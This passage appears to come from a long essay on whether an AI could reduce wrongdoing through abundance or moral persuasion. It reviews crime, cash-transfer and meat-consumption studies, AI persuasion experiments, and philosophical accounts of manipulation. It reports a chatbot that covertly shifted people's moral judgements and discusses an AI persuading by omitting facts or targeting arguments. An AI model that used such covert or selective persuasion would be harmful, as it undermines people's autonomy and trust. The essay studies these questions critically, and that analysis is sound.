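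Lotteries help separate these explanations, because chance decides who gets the money. Cesarini, Isen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Wealth Inhibit Criminal Behavior?*, matched about 280,000 Swedish lottery players to their criminal records. They compared players who had the same chances but won different amounts. About 2,100 of the prizes were worth more than $100,000.

For each $100,000 won, the share of players convicted of a crime within seven years rose by 0.19 percentage points, from an average of 3.77%. That rise could easily be chance, but the data rule out, with 95% confidence, a fall of more than 0.11 points, or about 3% of the average. The estimates for violent crime and for crimes committed for money were also close to zero, but they are less precise. Their margins of error include falls of up to about 20% in violent crime and 13% in crimes for money.

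For the United States, the researchers used tax records of nearly 1.2 million lottery winners to compare those who won large and small prizes. They used people who won eight years later to correct for other differences between the two groups. Again they found no significant effect, and could rule out a fall in imprisonment of more than about 6% for each $100,000 won. Even the poorest winners and those most likely to offend showed little sign of committing less crime. The 2023 version of *Does Wealth Inhibit Criminal Behavior?* uses the Swedish data alone to rule out an effect one fifth as large as the gap in crime between rich and poor.

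Some earlier studies did find that money reduces crime. In a 1978 study, former prisoners who received income support reoffended less, although a larger follow-up found no effect. Cesarini and colleagues point out that many of the programmes in these studies changed more than people's income. Some paid people only if they stayed out of trouble, so they were more like the payments for good conduct discussed earlier.

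The lottery results are strong evidence against the idea that most crime in rich countries comes from lack of money. They are weaker evidence about need, because Sweden has an extensive welfare system, so few of the winners were likely to have been stealing to eat. Studies of welfare payments suggest that need still motivates some crime, since crimes for money tend to rise towards the end of the payment period, when recipients are running out of money. But drug crime and domestic violence are higher when the money arrives, so a payment may prevent some crimes and lead to others.

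### Cash and violence at home

Money has had clearer effects on domestic violence in poor countries. In a trial in Kenya, the charity GiveDirectly gave unconditional cash to randomly chosen households poor enough to have thatched roofs. Haushofer, Ringdal and colleagues (2019) found in *Income Changes and Intimate Partner Violence* that giving women an average of $709 reduced physical violence against them by 0.26 standard deviations and sexual violence by 0.22. Giving it to men reduced physical violence by 0.18 standard deviations but, according to a summary of the study, did not reduce sexual violence. Physical violence also fell among women in the same villages whose households received nothing.

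The researchers think husbands use physical violence to get money or goods from their wives but dislike doing it, so a husband with more money has less reason to hit his wife. In their account, sexual violence does not serve this purpose and men who commit it enjoy it, so making them richer does not remove the motive. Sexual violence may have fallen when women received the money because they were better able to refuse or to leave.

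People's reports of violence at home are unreliable, however. *Spousal Disagreement in Reporting of Intimate Partner Violence in Kenya* (2020), by the same researchers, compares what husbands and wives said in separate, private interviews before receiving any money. Among 800 couples, 27% of wives said their husbands had been physically violent in the past six months, and 18% of husbands said they had been. Both spouses reported it in only 8% of couples. Some of the improvement could therefore be a change in what people were willing to report, although that would not easily explain why sexual violence fell only when women received the cash.

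Results elsewhere are mixed. *The impacts of economic interventions on intimate partner violence* (2022), by J-PAL, a research network that studies poverty, reviews 22 studies in low- and middle-income countries. Violence fell in nine, rose in two and did not change in seven. In the other four, it fell for some women and rose for others. *The way to a man's heart is through his stomach?* (Buller, Hidrobo and colleagues, 2016) describes one of the successes, a trial in Ecuador in which gifts of cash or food reduced physical or sexual violence by 30%. The average effect across many such programmes is smaller. The *Annual Research Review* of cash programmes cites a meta-analysis that found a fall of two to four percentage points.

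The most worrying result for the abundance argument comes from Mexico, where small payments to women reduced domestic violence by 37% but large ones made some husbands more aggressive, particularly older and less educated men. J-PAL suggests that these husbands could not accept their wives having such a large share of the household's income. The money may have started arguments about who was in charge, even if it ended those about how to pay for food.

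An AI that made everyone rich would not change husbands' and wives' shares in the same way. But a man whose authority at home rests on earning the money might lose that authority if nobody needed his wages, and he might react as the Mexican husbands did. His wife, however, could easily afford to leave him. Her ability to leave may be the most important way abundance would reduce domestic violence, because it would protect her even if he did not change. It would not help victims who cannot leave by themselves, such as small children.

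### What homicides are about

Abundance could prevent only a minority of killings, because most killers are not seeking money. Robberies account for only about 5% of homicides in the Americas, Europe and Oceania. Organised crime caused a further 19% of homicides worldwide in 2017, according to United Nations figures reported by Security Magazine. Even if abundance prevented all of these killings, roughly three quarters of homicides would remain. Abundance probably would not end all gang killings, since gang members also kill for revenge and reputation.

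Many of the remaining killings begin with a quarrel. In a study of nearly 600 homicides in Philadelphia around 1950, the criminologist Marvin Wolfgang found that about a third started with something trivial, such as an insult or a shove. Fewer than one in ten happened during a robbery. One city in one period can't represent the world, but arguments between people who know each other are a common cause of homicide in many countries.

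Comparisons between regions also suggest that wealth is only part of the explanation. In 2017 Asia had 2.3 homicides per 100,000 people and the Americas had 17.2, although Asia was much poorer on average. And homicide can fall substantially in a society far short of unlimited abundance. In the year to March 2025, the Office for National Statistics recorded 8.6 homicides per million people in England and Wales, the lowest rate since 1977.

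The anthropologist Alan Fiske and the psychologist Tage Rai offer a more radical reason to doubt the abundance argument. In *Virtuous Violence* (2014), they argue that most violence is morally motivated. They mean that the people who commit it feel that it is right, or even their duty, not that it actually is right. People use violence, they say, to create, protect or restore relationships as they think these ought to be. A father beats his son to teach him respect, a gang member shoots his friend's killer out of loyalty, and a duellist fights because he believes a gentleman must answer an insult.

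If Fiske and Rai are right, abundance would not prevent most violence. A man who believes he must avenge his brother will not change his mind because he is well fed and housed. The priests who performed human sacrifices had a similar sense of duty. If they thought the gods wanted a child only in return for rain, irrigation might have led them to stop, but if they thought they owed the gods a child in any case, a good harvest might have seemed like another reason to sacrifice one.

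The main objection is that Fiske and Rai stretch the word "moral" too far. A husband who beats his wife for disobeying him may think he is defending the proper order of a family, but he is also getting his own way. If every attempt to control another person counts as moral, the theory is very hard to refute. People also invent justifications afterwards, so an attacker's claim that his victim deserved it is poor evidence of why he attacked. Fiske and Rai also rely heavily on examples from history and anthropology, which can show that moral violence exists in many societies but not that it accounts for most violence.

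The Kenyan trial gives these critics some support. If husbands had hit their wives only out of a sense of duty, a few hundred dollars should have made little difference. The weaker claim that much violence is morally motivated still seems right, given how many people have killed for revenge, honour or religion. Even this weaker claim implies that abundance could not end violence by itself.

### Meat and other harms that grow with income

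Abundance makes some wrongs more common. The clearest example is killing animals for food. People in poor countries eat little meat mainly because they can't afford more, and they usually buy more as their incomes rise. In China, the annual meat supply per person rose from less than 5 kilograms in 1961 to more than 60 kilograms in recent years.

The world produces about 44 kilograms of meat per person each year, while the United States consumes roughly 120. If everyone ate as much meat as Americans do, from the same mix of species, people would kill about 225 billion land animals a year instead of 83 billion. An AI that made everyone as rich as Americans, and did nothing else, might therefore cause more killing than it prevented.

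This increase is not inevitable. Meat eating seems to level off once a country is rich enough, and it has recently fallen in a few countries, including Germany. Indians eat far less meat than people in countries with similar incomes, largely for religious and cultural reasons. But if meat eating levelled off at a high rate, there would still be far more animal deaths than today, so the AI would have to be careful about what it made abundant. Very cheap cultivated chicken would spare animals, but very cheap grain and automated farms would make it easier to raise and kill them.

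If cultivated meat cost almost nothing, meat from slaughtered animals might become a rare luxury, and some people would want it for that reason. It would then be a positional good, valued because most people don't have it. Far fewer animals would probably be killed than today, since a status symbol has to stay scarce, but greater abundance would not remove the demand.

Hume's essay gives a deeper reason why plenty may not help animals. He imagined creatures so much weaker than people that they could never make anyone feel their resentment. He thought people ought to treat such creatures gently but would owe them no justice, and that animals are plainly in this position. He also observed that Europeans' power over Indigenous Americans had tempted them to "throw off all restraints of justice, and even of humanity". One can reject his view that animals are owed no justice and still accept the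 prediction that victims who cannot resist will depend on the compassion of the people who have power over them. A richer person isn't necessarily more compassionate. The British householders who insisted on using climbing boys lived in large houses and could easily have paid for soot doors.

Wealth can also give people the means to do harm. Economists have suggested that some offences, such as using illegal drugs, may rise with wealth because people treat them as something to spend money on. The same could be true of more serious wrongs. A cruel man who no longer has to work has more time to hurt people, and an AI that made products cheap would have to exclude weapons.

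### From a lottery prize to radical abundance

A $100,000 prize is very different from a world in which nobody lacks anything, mainly because the prize leaves prices unchanged. A stolen car is still worth $20,000 after someone wins the lottery. If an AI gave a car to anyone who asked, nobody would pay for a stolen one. In Hume's argument, theft disappears because stolen goods are worthless, not because thieves have become rich enough to lose interest in money. The lottery study did not test this, so its results are compatible with abundance ending nearly all theft of ordinary goods.

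The study is more discouraging about rank. A lottery winner becomes richer than the neighbours as well as richer than before. Universal abundance would lift everyone together and so would not make anyone feel more important than other people. If low status caused much of the crime in Sweden, a large prize should have reduced it more than universal abundance would, yet it did not measurably reduce it. However, money may be a poor way to buy the kind of status that offenders want. A young man who fights to impress his friends may care much more about looking brave than rich.

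Growing up amid plenty might also affect people more than becoming rich as an adult. Cesarini and colleagues found no sign that lottery winners' children committed less crime, but their Swedish estimate is imprecise. On average, 10.8% of children were convicted by age 25, and the estimate does not rule out a fall of 0.92 percentage points for each $100,000 won. These children also still lived among families who had not won. An AI could enrich whole neighbourhoods, which might reduce crime through better schools and safer streets as well as higher family income.

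The Kenyan result is hard to extrapolate for the opposite reason. The households were very poor, so $709 could settle many urgent arguments about money. Ten times as much would not reduce violence by ten times as much, because couples with enough to live on have few such arguments left. The gains from ending severe poverty are probably large, but further wealth would add less and less.

People in rich countries already have more food, warmth and medicine than almost anyone in Hume's time could have expected. Few of them steal bread, and far fewer kill one another than in the Middle Ages, although courts, police and changing manners may have reduced killing more than wealth did. But they still defraud, assault and humiliate one another. The last large increase in wealth did not end these wrongs, so it would be surprising if another one did.

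### What would still be scarce

Some land would remain scarce however much an AI could produce. If it grew food in tanks, it could free enormous areas of farmland, and most people could have as much space as they wanted. But if two peoples both regard a hill as holy, even a perfect replica would be useless to believers, because they care about what happened on the original.

People have a limited amount of attention to give one another. If 1,000 people each spend two hours a day listening to others, that makes 2,000 hours of listening, or an average of two hours for each person. Someone who speaks to 500 of them for two hours uses half of that total. An AI could listen patiently to everyone, and many lonely people might be content with that, but it could not give all 1,000 people a large human audience.

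The economist Roy Harrod, whose work influenced Hirsch, thought that most people could never have a mansion because it takes so many servants to run one. Robots could solve that problem by doing the cleaning, but they could not satisfy someone who wants *people* to serve him. Not everyone can have human servants, because for every person with two full-time servants, two others have to be servants. Power over others is inherently scarce, since one person can have it only if someone else is subject to it.

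In wrongs such as domestic abuse and bullying, the wrongdoer often wants the victim's submission. The AI could offer imitations of this power, such as games in which anyone can rule an empire of characters that cannot suffer. These might satisfy some people, but they might also strengthen a taste for ruling others that players then act on at home.

Abundance would also create a new motive for wrongdoing. If one AI supplied nearly everything, whoever controlled it could decide what everyone else received. People who would never bother to steal a coat might lie or kill for that control. The AI could lower the stakes by giving every person a share that no government or company could take away. It would then have to refuse anyone who tried to gain control of the rest, including people it otherwise wanted to please.

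## How far argument changes moral conduct

Persuasion, the last of the five gentle routes, works on people's moral opinions, which abundance would leave much as they are. Rational persuasion means changing someone's mind with honest reasons and evidence that they can weigh. Las Casas trusted something like it to end human sacrifice without an army. An argument can change what someone judges to be wrong and what they do, and either change may last or fade. A fair test therefore has to measure judgment, conduct and the duration of each change separately.

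As an invented example, suppose an AI talks to 1,000 people who eat chicken. By the end of the conversation, 400 of them think that killing chickens for food is wrong. In the next week, 100 of those 400 stop buying chicken, and a year later 20 are still not buying it. A researcher who only asked for opinions after the conversation would report a success rate of 40%, but the rate measured by what people buy a year later is 2%. Most research on persuasion only measures opinions after the conversation, because it is much easier to ask people what they think than to watch what they do for a year.

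### Philosophy classes and campus lunches

*Do ethics classes influence student behavior?* (Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer, 2020) used campus food receipts from the University of California, Riverside. Students could pay with their student cards, and the receipts listed each item.

The three philosophers expected different results. Cokelet and Singer, who is famous for defending vegetarianism, expected students to buy less meat after a class on the ethics of eating it. Schwitzgebel expected no detectable change. His earlier research had found that philosophy professors are much more likely than other professors to call eating meat wrong, but report eating it about as often.

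In four large introductory courses, some discussion groups covered the ethics of eating meat while others covered giving to charity. Students in the meat groups read a ten-page article by the philosopher James Rachels, discussed it for 50 minutes, and could watch an 11-minute film with footage from factory farms. About a week later, 43% of students in the meat groups agreed that eating factory-farmed meat is unethical, compared with 29% of students in the charity groups.

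The researchers obtained 13,642 receipts for 495 of the students. Before the classes, 52% of purchases of at least $4.99, about the price of a cheeseburger, contained meat in both groups. Afterwards the figure stayed at 52% in the charity groups but fell to 45% in the meat groups, and the difference lasted for at least several weeks. The researchers could find only one student who seemed to have given up meat completely, so most of the fall came from students who bought it a little less often.

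A second test in the same experiment found no difference between the groups. The students received $10 vouchers for a campus restaurant, and 10% of those who used them in each group chose something without meat. But students used only a third of the vouchers, so this test could have missed a difference of six percentage points. The experiment was also weaker because the researchers could not assign students to groups entirely at random, and because all the teaching assistants who led the meat discussions were vegetarians.

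The same philosophers repeated the experiment with 730 students and mostly non-vegetarian assistants. *Students Eat Less Meat After Studying Meat Ethics* (Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer, 2023) reports that meat fell from 30% to 23% of all purchases among students who took the class and stayed at about 30% among those who did not. The fall was about as large in groups whose assistants ate meat. Together, the two experiments are good evidence that a single class can change what some students buy.

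It is less clear that the argument caused the change. Schwitzgebel told *Scientific American* after the first experiment that he suspected social influence had the most effect and rational argument the least, though his co-authors thought reason mattered more than he did. The second experiment showed that the effect did not require vegetarian assistants, but students also influence one another. At the end of each class, students could anonymously pledge to avoid factory-farmed meat for 24 hours. Overall 39% did so, but the share ranged from 5% in one group to 79% in another, even though all the groups had read the same article. One assistant saw a student stand up and announce that they would pledge, which seemed to encourage others.

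Half of the groups in the second experiment also watched the film. Their opinions changed no more than those of the other groups, but their meat purchases fell by about nine percentage points, compared with five in the groups that only read and talked. That difference may be chance, since there were receipts for only 113 students. If it is real, the film affected what students bought without affecting their opinions.

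In both experiments, students' opinions only weakly predicted their purchases. After the second, students who agreed that eating factory-farmed meat is unethical bought meat in 20% of their purchases, compared with 26% for everyone else. In the first, the correlation between this opinion and the share of purchases with meat was −0.13, so opinion accounted for less than 2% of the variation in purchases. Even students' stated plans to avoid such meat accounted for only about 5%. Intentions account for 28% of the variation in health behaviour on average, according to a review cited in *Simulating Persuasive Dialogues on Meat Reduction with Generative Agents* (2025). The receipts covered only part of what the students ate, so the true connection is probably somewhat stronger.

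The effect may not last either. Schwitzgebel and colleagues describe an experiment by Jalil, Tasoff and Bustamante, who followed 215 students at another Californian college for an academic year. After a class on how meat affects health and the climate, the share of meals with meat fell from 58% to 54%, then slowly returned to about its old level. The psychologist Nina Strohminger predicted that the effect on the Riverside students would fade too.

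### Other attempts to reduce meat eating

Californian students might be unusually easy or hard to persuade. Green, Smith and Mathur (2025), in *Meaningfully reducing consumption of meat and animal products is an unsolved problem*, combined 41 randomised trials totalling about 87,000 participants. They included only trials that measured what people ate at least a day later. Some trials tested arguments, while others tested psychological techniques or changes in how food was presented.

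On average, these efforts reduced consumption of meat and other animal products by 0.07 standard deviations. If half of all meals contain meat, this is roughly three or four fewer meat meals in every hundred meals. The authors conclude that nobody has a proven way to achieve a large reduction. Campaigns against red and processed meat reduced consumption of those meats by more, 0.25 standard deviations. But the trials do not show whether people ate more chicken instead, and if they did, the campaigns may have increased the number of animals killed.

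The Unjournal, which commissions public reviews of research, asked two experts to assess this work, and both had serious criticisms. In *Evaluation 1* (2025), an anonymous reviewer praised the statistics but objected that the researchers had relied on earlier reviews and Google Scholar instead of searching the standard databases. In *Evaluation 2*, Matthew Jané (2025) thought the researchers had guessed too often when calculating effects and had not properly assessed the risk of bias. When a trial reported only that a result was not significant, they recorded an effect of 0.01. They also used just one outcome from each trial.

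Green replied in David Reinstein's *Can we do useful meta analysis* (2025) that a conventional search would have meant sifting through tens of thousands of papers, most of them irrelevant. He also said that strict rules for including trials protected against bias better than a formal checklist would.

The critics give good reasons not to rely on the exact figure of 0.07. Recording 0.01 for missing results could make the average too low, while unpublished failed trials could make it too high. But a method that reliably halved people's meat eating would be hard to overlook in any search, so the main conclusion is probably right.

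A small effect can still be worth having. Schwitzgebel and colleagues cite a calculation that if everyone in the United States ate 3% less meat, 256 million fewer land animals would be raised and killed each year. An AI that could talk to everyone might achieve this with very little effort, but it would need another way to address the remaining 97% of meat consumption.

### AI against champion debaters

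Unlike most human persuaders, an AI system can talk to many people at once without getting tired or running out of facts. It can also answer each person's own objections. In experiments for *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), British adults changed their political opinions 41% to 52% more after a conversation with an AI than after reading a message it had written.

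*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with skilled human persuaders. Participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI without being told which, and rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the topics, had about eight hours of paid preparation and could win up to £1,000. The table shows how much each group raised agreement compared with a chat unrelated to politics.

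| Persuader | Rise in agreement (points) |
|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI | about 13 |

The AI beat the elite debaters by 4.6 points. Of the people who had opposed a proposal, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a person. Forty-three of the debaters then had two four-hour sessions with a tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. They still lost to the AI afterwards, and their small improvement could have been due to chance.

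The AI had a large advantage in speed. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers made the AI write at human speed and length, it did no better than the coached debaters, and the number of factual claims it made in a conversation fell from about 37 to 12. Across all the groups, the number of claims predicted persuasiveness very well. The AI seems to have been more persuasive because it supplied more information, not because it reasoned better.

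Hackenburg and colleagues found that false claims were about as persuasive as true ones, and that people could hardly tell when a conversation partner was making things up. This is a problem for anyone who hopes that better arguments win. The earlier study of political persuasion, which involved almost 77,000 participants and 19 AI models, found that the more densely the models packed their arguments with facts, the more persuasive they became and the less accurate their facts were, according to LSE's *Chatbots can influence political views, new study finds* (2025).

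A moral AI that used only true claims might not lose much persuasive power. If true claims persuade as well as false ones, it only needs to know enough of them, and a very capable AI would know a great many. But in that case, honesty would also give it no persuasive advantage over a dishonest rival. It is also unclear whether a listener can weigh 37 claims as reasons in a short chat, even if every one is true, and the answer depends partly on what counts as manipulation.

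The experiments probably overstate what an AI could do in ordinary life. The participants were paid to have these conversations, which typically lasted 14 minutes, and few people would spend that long listening to a stranger argue against what they eat. The topics were also government policies, and people can change their minds about a policy without changing how they live.

### How quickly persuasion fades

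In September 2026 the researchers recontacted the people who had discussed policies, five to ten months after their conversations. Among those who answered, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, so about 14% of it remained. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero. Much more seems to remain after one month. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* found that between 36% and 42% of its original effect was still present at that point.

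An AI could repeat the conversation, but nobody has yet tested how well that works. As a rough guide, suppose that each conversation raises agreement by 13 points and that 40% of the total gain remains a month later, when the next one takes place. The gains build up until agreement is about 22 points above its original level after each conversation and about 9 points above it just before the next. If the conversations are a year apart and 14% of the gain remains, agreement is only about two points above its original level before each new conversation, however many years this continues.

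If the simple model is even roughly right, the AI would need to keep talking to people for as long as it wanted the change to last. Raising the same moral subject with everyone every month, for life, would be much more intrusive than an occasional conversation, which is easy to ignore. Real people might not follow the model, though. They might get bored and stop listening, or they might adopt the opinion as their own and need no more reminders.

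Moral opinions may fade less if people act on them early. Someone who has learned to cook six meals without meat can keep making them without remembering the argument clearly. This could explain why the Riverside students showed no sign of returning to their old habits within several weeks, although the students in the year-long experiment eventually did.

### When people act without changing their minds

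Fewer experiments have tested whether AI can change conduct. In the last part of the debater study, participants could give any share of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Talking to an AI raised the average donation by 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for talking to professional fundraisers. When participants received another £1 about four and a half months later, neither kind of conversation had a detectable effect on how much they donated.

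Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, asked people to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. To sign, people had to go to a separate website and enter their name and email address. The two experiments involved 14,779 people in Britain. Talking to an AI about the petition for about seven minutes raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second.

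The researchers also measured how much people's support for the petitions changed. Across 15 versions of the conversation in the first experiment and eight in the second, the versions that changed opinions most were not the ones that produced the most signatures. The correlations between opinion change and signatures were 0.05 and 0.18, neither significantly different from zero. With so few versions, the experiments could have missed a moderate correlation, but there was clearly no strong one.

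In the second experiment, each version used a different method of persuasion. Giving people information about the issue was among the best ways to change their opinions but the worst way to get signatures, although it still raised signing by 16.2 points. Helping people plan when and how they would act raised it by 21.2 points. Letting the AI combine all the methods raised it the most, by 23.7 points.

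The two effects also appeared in different people. Opinions changed mostly among those who had not supported the petition, while the extra signatures came mostly from people who already supported it. A conversation can therefore change someone's opinion without changing what they do, or lead them to act on an opinion they already held.

All these actions required very little of people. A signature takes a minute or two. In another experiment, charity appeals written by AI raised slightly more than appeals written by people, but participants had only ten cents to give away (Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg, 2026, *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?*). Someone who gives up meat has to make the same choice at about a thousand meals a year, and a man who gives up violence has to restrain himself when he is angriest. Success with small, single actions is weak evidence that AI could produce changes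 like these.

### Moral judgements that move in either direction

The experiments closest to moral persuasion are small. Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, asked 53 people in Hong Kong to rate on a nine-point scale how immoral various acts were, such as a manager promoting a relative who does poor work. The participants then discussed some of the acts with a chatbot that secretly tried to change their ratings. It argued for a more lenient view of acts they had rated above five and a stricter view of those they had rated below five.

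It succeeded in both directions, raising low ratings from 3.2 to 4.4 on average and lowering high ratings from 7.5 to 7.0. The changes had not faded two weeks later, when the averages among the 47 people who returned were 4.7 and 6.8. The participants found this chatbot no more convincing than one that had discussed neutral subjects with them, which suggests they did not notice its aim. Their views on how severely to punish the wrongdoers changed much less, and the researchers did not measure anyone's conduct.

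Some of this movement could have happened without the chatbot. Ratings vary from day to day, so people who give an unusually high or low rating once tend to give a more moderate one the next time. This chatbot always pushed towards the middle, so its influence would look much the same as this natural drift. Teng and colleagues say that further analysis excluded this explanation. Ratings in the neutral conversations did not change on average, but that is only weak evidence against it, because high ratings that fell and low ratings that rose would cancel out.

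Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, avoided this problem by randomly assigning people to one of two chatbots. One reasoned from moral rules, such as never using a person as a mere means, and the other from consequences. After discussing 20 moral dilemmas, 124 participants had moved towards their chatbot's approach, and most of the change remained two weeks later.

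In a second experiment, with 274 Americans, people who had talked to the rule-based chatbot became more attached to moral rules. The researchers estimate that this made them less willing to support ten of eleven new policies that the chatbot had not discussed, including mandatory vaccination and limits on gun ownership. The researchers had predicted this side effect. A moral AI that changed how people reason about one wrong might therefore change their views on many other subjects, and it would have to check that those changes were also for the better.

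These results suggest that AI can change moral judgements, but not that it does so because it is right. If one chatbot can persuade people that nepotism is worse than they thought, and another can persuade them that it is not so bad, then persuasion does not depend much on truth. A moral AI would argue for true conclusions, but it could not count on winning if other AIs were arguing for false ones.

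The one experiment about meat had no comparison group. Karakaş and Jaeger (2025), in *Changes in attitudes toward meat consumption after chatting with a large language model*, questioned 101 people before and after a short conversation with ChatGPT. Afterwards they felt less committed to eating meat and were less inclined to think it natural or necessary, though some may only have given the answers they thought the researchers wanted. Their belief that meat is enjoyable, which is one of the main reasons people keep buying it, did not weaken.

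### People who already accept the argument

An AI that reasoned about ethics much better than people do would have most to offer those who reject a true conclusion because of a mistake. For example, one shopper may think that chickens hardly feel pain, while another thinks that a single customer can't affect how many chickens farmers raise. A philosophy class gives both of them the same article, but an AI could find out what each one doubts and respond to that. It might also discover arguments that no philosopher has thought of. Nobody has tested such an AI, so any estimate of how many minds it would change is a guess.

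A moral AI's arguments would have less to offer people who already agree with them. Professional ethicists know the existing moral arguments better than almost anyone, but in a series of studies described by Schwitzgebel and colleagues, they behaved no better than other professors on a wide range of measures, including giving to charity, answering students' emails and keeping in touch with their mothers. If knowing moral arguments well were enough to change conduct, we would expect ethicists to behave at least somewhat better.

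One reply is that ethicists are also unusually good at inventing excuses, and that a superior reasoner could refute each one as it came up. This would probably help some people. A man who says that eating meat is wrong "in theory" may never have considered how wrong, and a patient conversation might convince him that it matters more than he assumed. But he might also end the conversation, and an AI that stopped him from doing so would be doing more than persuading him.

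People can also fail to act for reasons unrelated to moral argument. Some misjudge how much they would have to give up. In the Los Angeles dining hall, most students who tried the plant-based burrito liked it, but few of the others expected to, so a free sample might have been more effective than a lecture. Others mean to change but forget when they are hungry, and the kind of planning that increased signatures in the petition study might help them. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues leave open whether their results would apply to harder changes such as dieting.

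Some people understand and accept the argument that a food is wrong to eat, but care more about eating it. They have not necessarily made any mistake that an AI could correct. Some philosophers hold that anyone who sincerely judges an act to be wrong must feel some desire to avoid it, but even they usually accept that another desire can be stronger. In such cases, the AI would do better to make stopping less of a loss, for example with a cheaper and tastier substitute. The argument would still be useful, because people who accept it have a reason to try the substitute that other shoppers lack.

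Many violent people already agree that violence is wrong. The men who had therapy in the Liberian trial committed fewer crimes after practising self-control rather than hearing a better argument against robbery. An AI could offer that sort of coaching at any hour to anyone who wanted it, but people who don't want to change could decline it.

Persuasion may be more effective in politics than in private life, because voting or signing a petition takes little time and doesn't require people to change their own habits first. Nearly half of the Americans in the Sentience Institute's survey said they supported a ban on slaughterhouses, and an AI might find it easier to persuade them to vote for one than to stop buying meat. But a ban relies on the threat of punishing sellers, so even if the AI used only argument, the killing would end because a majority had decided to force everyone else to stop.

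## Where persuasion becomes manipulation

A moral AI would argue only for true conclusions, but it could still wrong the people it persuaded, for example by frightening them or mentioning only the facts it knew would move them. Manipulation is influence that works by misleading someone, pressuring them or bypassing their reasoning. Philosophers disagree about its exact definition, and under some definitions an AI that was always right could do almost anything short of making threats without counting as manipulative.

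### Four accounts of manipulation

One common view, that manipulation bypasses the target's reason, leaves out most everyday manipulation, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) points out. The view would clearly cover a message that flashed up too briefly to notice but made people buy a drink, though such advertising probably works far less well than its reputation suggests. It does not cover a man who makes his sister feel guilty until she lends him money, because he needs her to think about what he says. Widening the account to every influence that isn't rational would cover too much. Someone who wears a good suit to an interview gives the employer very little evidence of how they will work, but few people would call that manipulation.

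The philosopher Robert Noggle proposed in 1996 that manipulators try to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the standards that apply to them. A belief falls short if it is false, and an emotion if it doesn't suit the situation. Shakespeare's Iago manipulates Othello by giving him false beliefs and a jealousy that the facts don't justify. Nagging is a counterexample, because a teenager who asks for a new phone forty times may wear his parents down without misleading them. Noggle has since replied that such pressure also works through a mistake, since the parents give in against their own better judgement.

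If killing chickens is seriously wrong, a man who eats them ought to feel some guilt. On Noggle's original account, an AI that made him feel exactly the right amount would not be manipulating him, whatever method it used, because the emotion would not be faulty. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy similarly suggests that making someone feel guilty may not be manipulative if what they want to do is seriously immoral.

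*Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines manipulation as hidden influence, which the target isn't aware of and couldn't easily become aware of. One example is a shopping app that secretly works out when its users are tired and shows them sweets at those times. But some manipulation is obvious. When teenagers mock a friend until he smokes, he can see both their aim and their method.

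Michael Klenk defines manipulators as people who don't care whether their method shows the target any reasons for doing what they want. This account suits software well. A program that tries thousands of notifications and keeps those that increase sales doesn't intend to mislead anyone, but its designers may never have asked whether the notifications give customers a reason to buy. The job applicant is a problem for Klenk too, because she may not care whether her suit tells the employer anything relevant. The account also seems to miss manipulators who care deeply about reasons, such as a persuader who hides a fact because she is sure it would lead her listener to the wrong conclusion.

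Since every account has counterexamples, some philosophers doubt that any single definition of manipulation is possible. In *Between Reason and Coercion*, Blumenthal-Barby (2012) recommends relying less on the label and asking more specific questions. Does the influence block or burden any of the person's options? Does the person know that someone is influencing them, and how? What do they think of it, or what would they think if they knew? She adds that the answers depend on the relationship, because people may reasonably expect more openness from a doctor than from a salesman.

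### True reasons, unfairly chosen

*Is Rational Manipulation Permissible?* (Breakey, 2023) gives the example of Anna, who is trying to persuade Bob of her views on abortion. She knows some accurate facts about fetal development that Bob would probably count against her position. She thinks that would be a mistake, so she leaves them out. Breakey calls this rational manipulation. Anna gives Bob only sound arguments for a conclusion she sincerely believes, but she secretly controls the information he reasons with.

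A moral AI would often be tempted to leave out facts that could mislead people. For example, harvesting crops kills some field mice, and a man who learned this might decide that eating lentils is as bad as eating chicken, forgetting that chickens eat crops too. The AI could explain this, but leaving out the mice would be quicker and might work better.

Breakey thinks some omissions aren't manipulative. A persuader who has two minutes may use them for the points she thinks most important, and she needn't repeat what the listener already knows. A lawyer who presents only one side doesn't manipulate the jury, because jurors expect it. Anna's silence is wrong because Bob takes her to be giving him a frank account. His new belief is also fragile, since he may abandon it and stop trusting Anna if he later hears the facts she left out from someone else.

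Breakey thinks that even an infallible persuader can fail to respect someone's right to make up their own mind, so being correct would not excuse the AI.

Choosing the audience can mislead people too. In *Wrongful Rational Persuasion Online*, Mitchell and Douglas (2024) count persuasion as rational if the persuader changes the listener's attitude only by stating genuine reasons, the listener changes because they recognise those reasons, and the persuader intends all this. They argue that such persuasion can still interfere with a person's ability to decide for themselves, lead them into a mistake, or treat them as less than an equal. They think this is especially likely online, where it can also affect far more people.

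The philosopher Moti Gorin imagines a politician who finds out what voters want, gives them good arguments for it and keeps his promises, but cares only about staying in office. The voters are right about his policies but misunderstand his motives. In an article on targeted messages, Mitchell argues that deciding who sees which arguments can mislead an audience even when all the arguments are rational. For example, an AI might tell a runner only about the health benefits of beans and a poor student only that they are cheap, when its reason for speaking to either of them is to save chickens.

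Marin (2024), in *Toxic Online Environments are what Makes Rational Persuasion Become Wrongful*, blames the setting instead. Someone who looks online for a healthier diet can find good arguments for several, and may follow whichever they happen to read about first. The setting may excuse an ordinary writer who can't control what else her readers see, but it would not excuse an AI that could decide what millions of people read first.

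### When giving reasons is disrespectful

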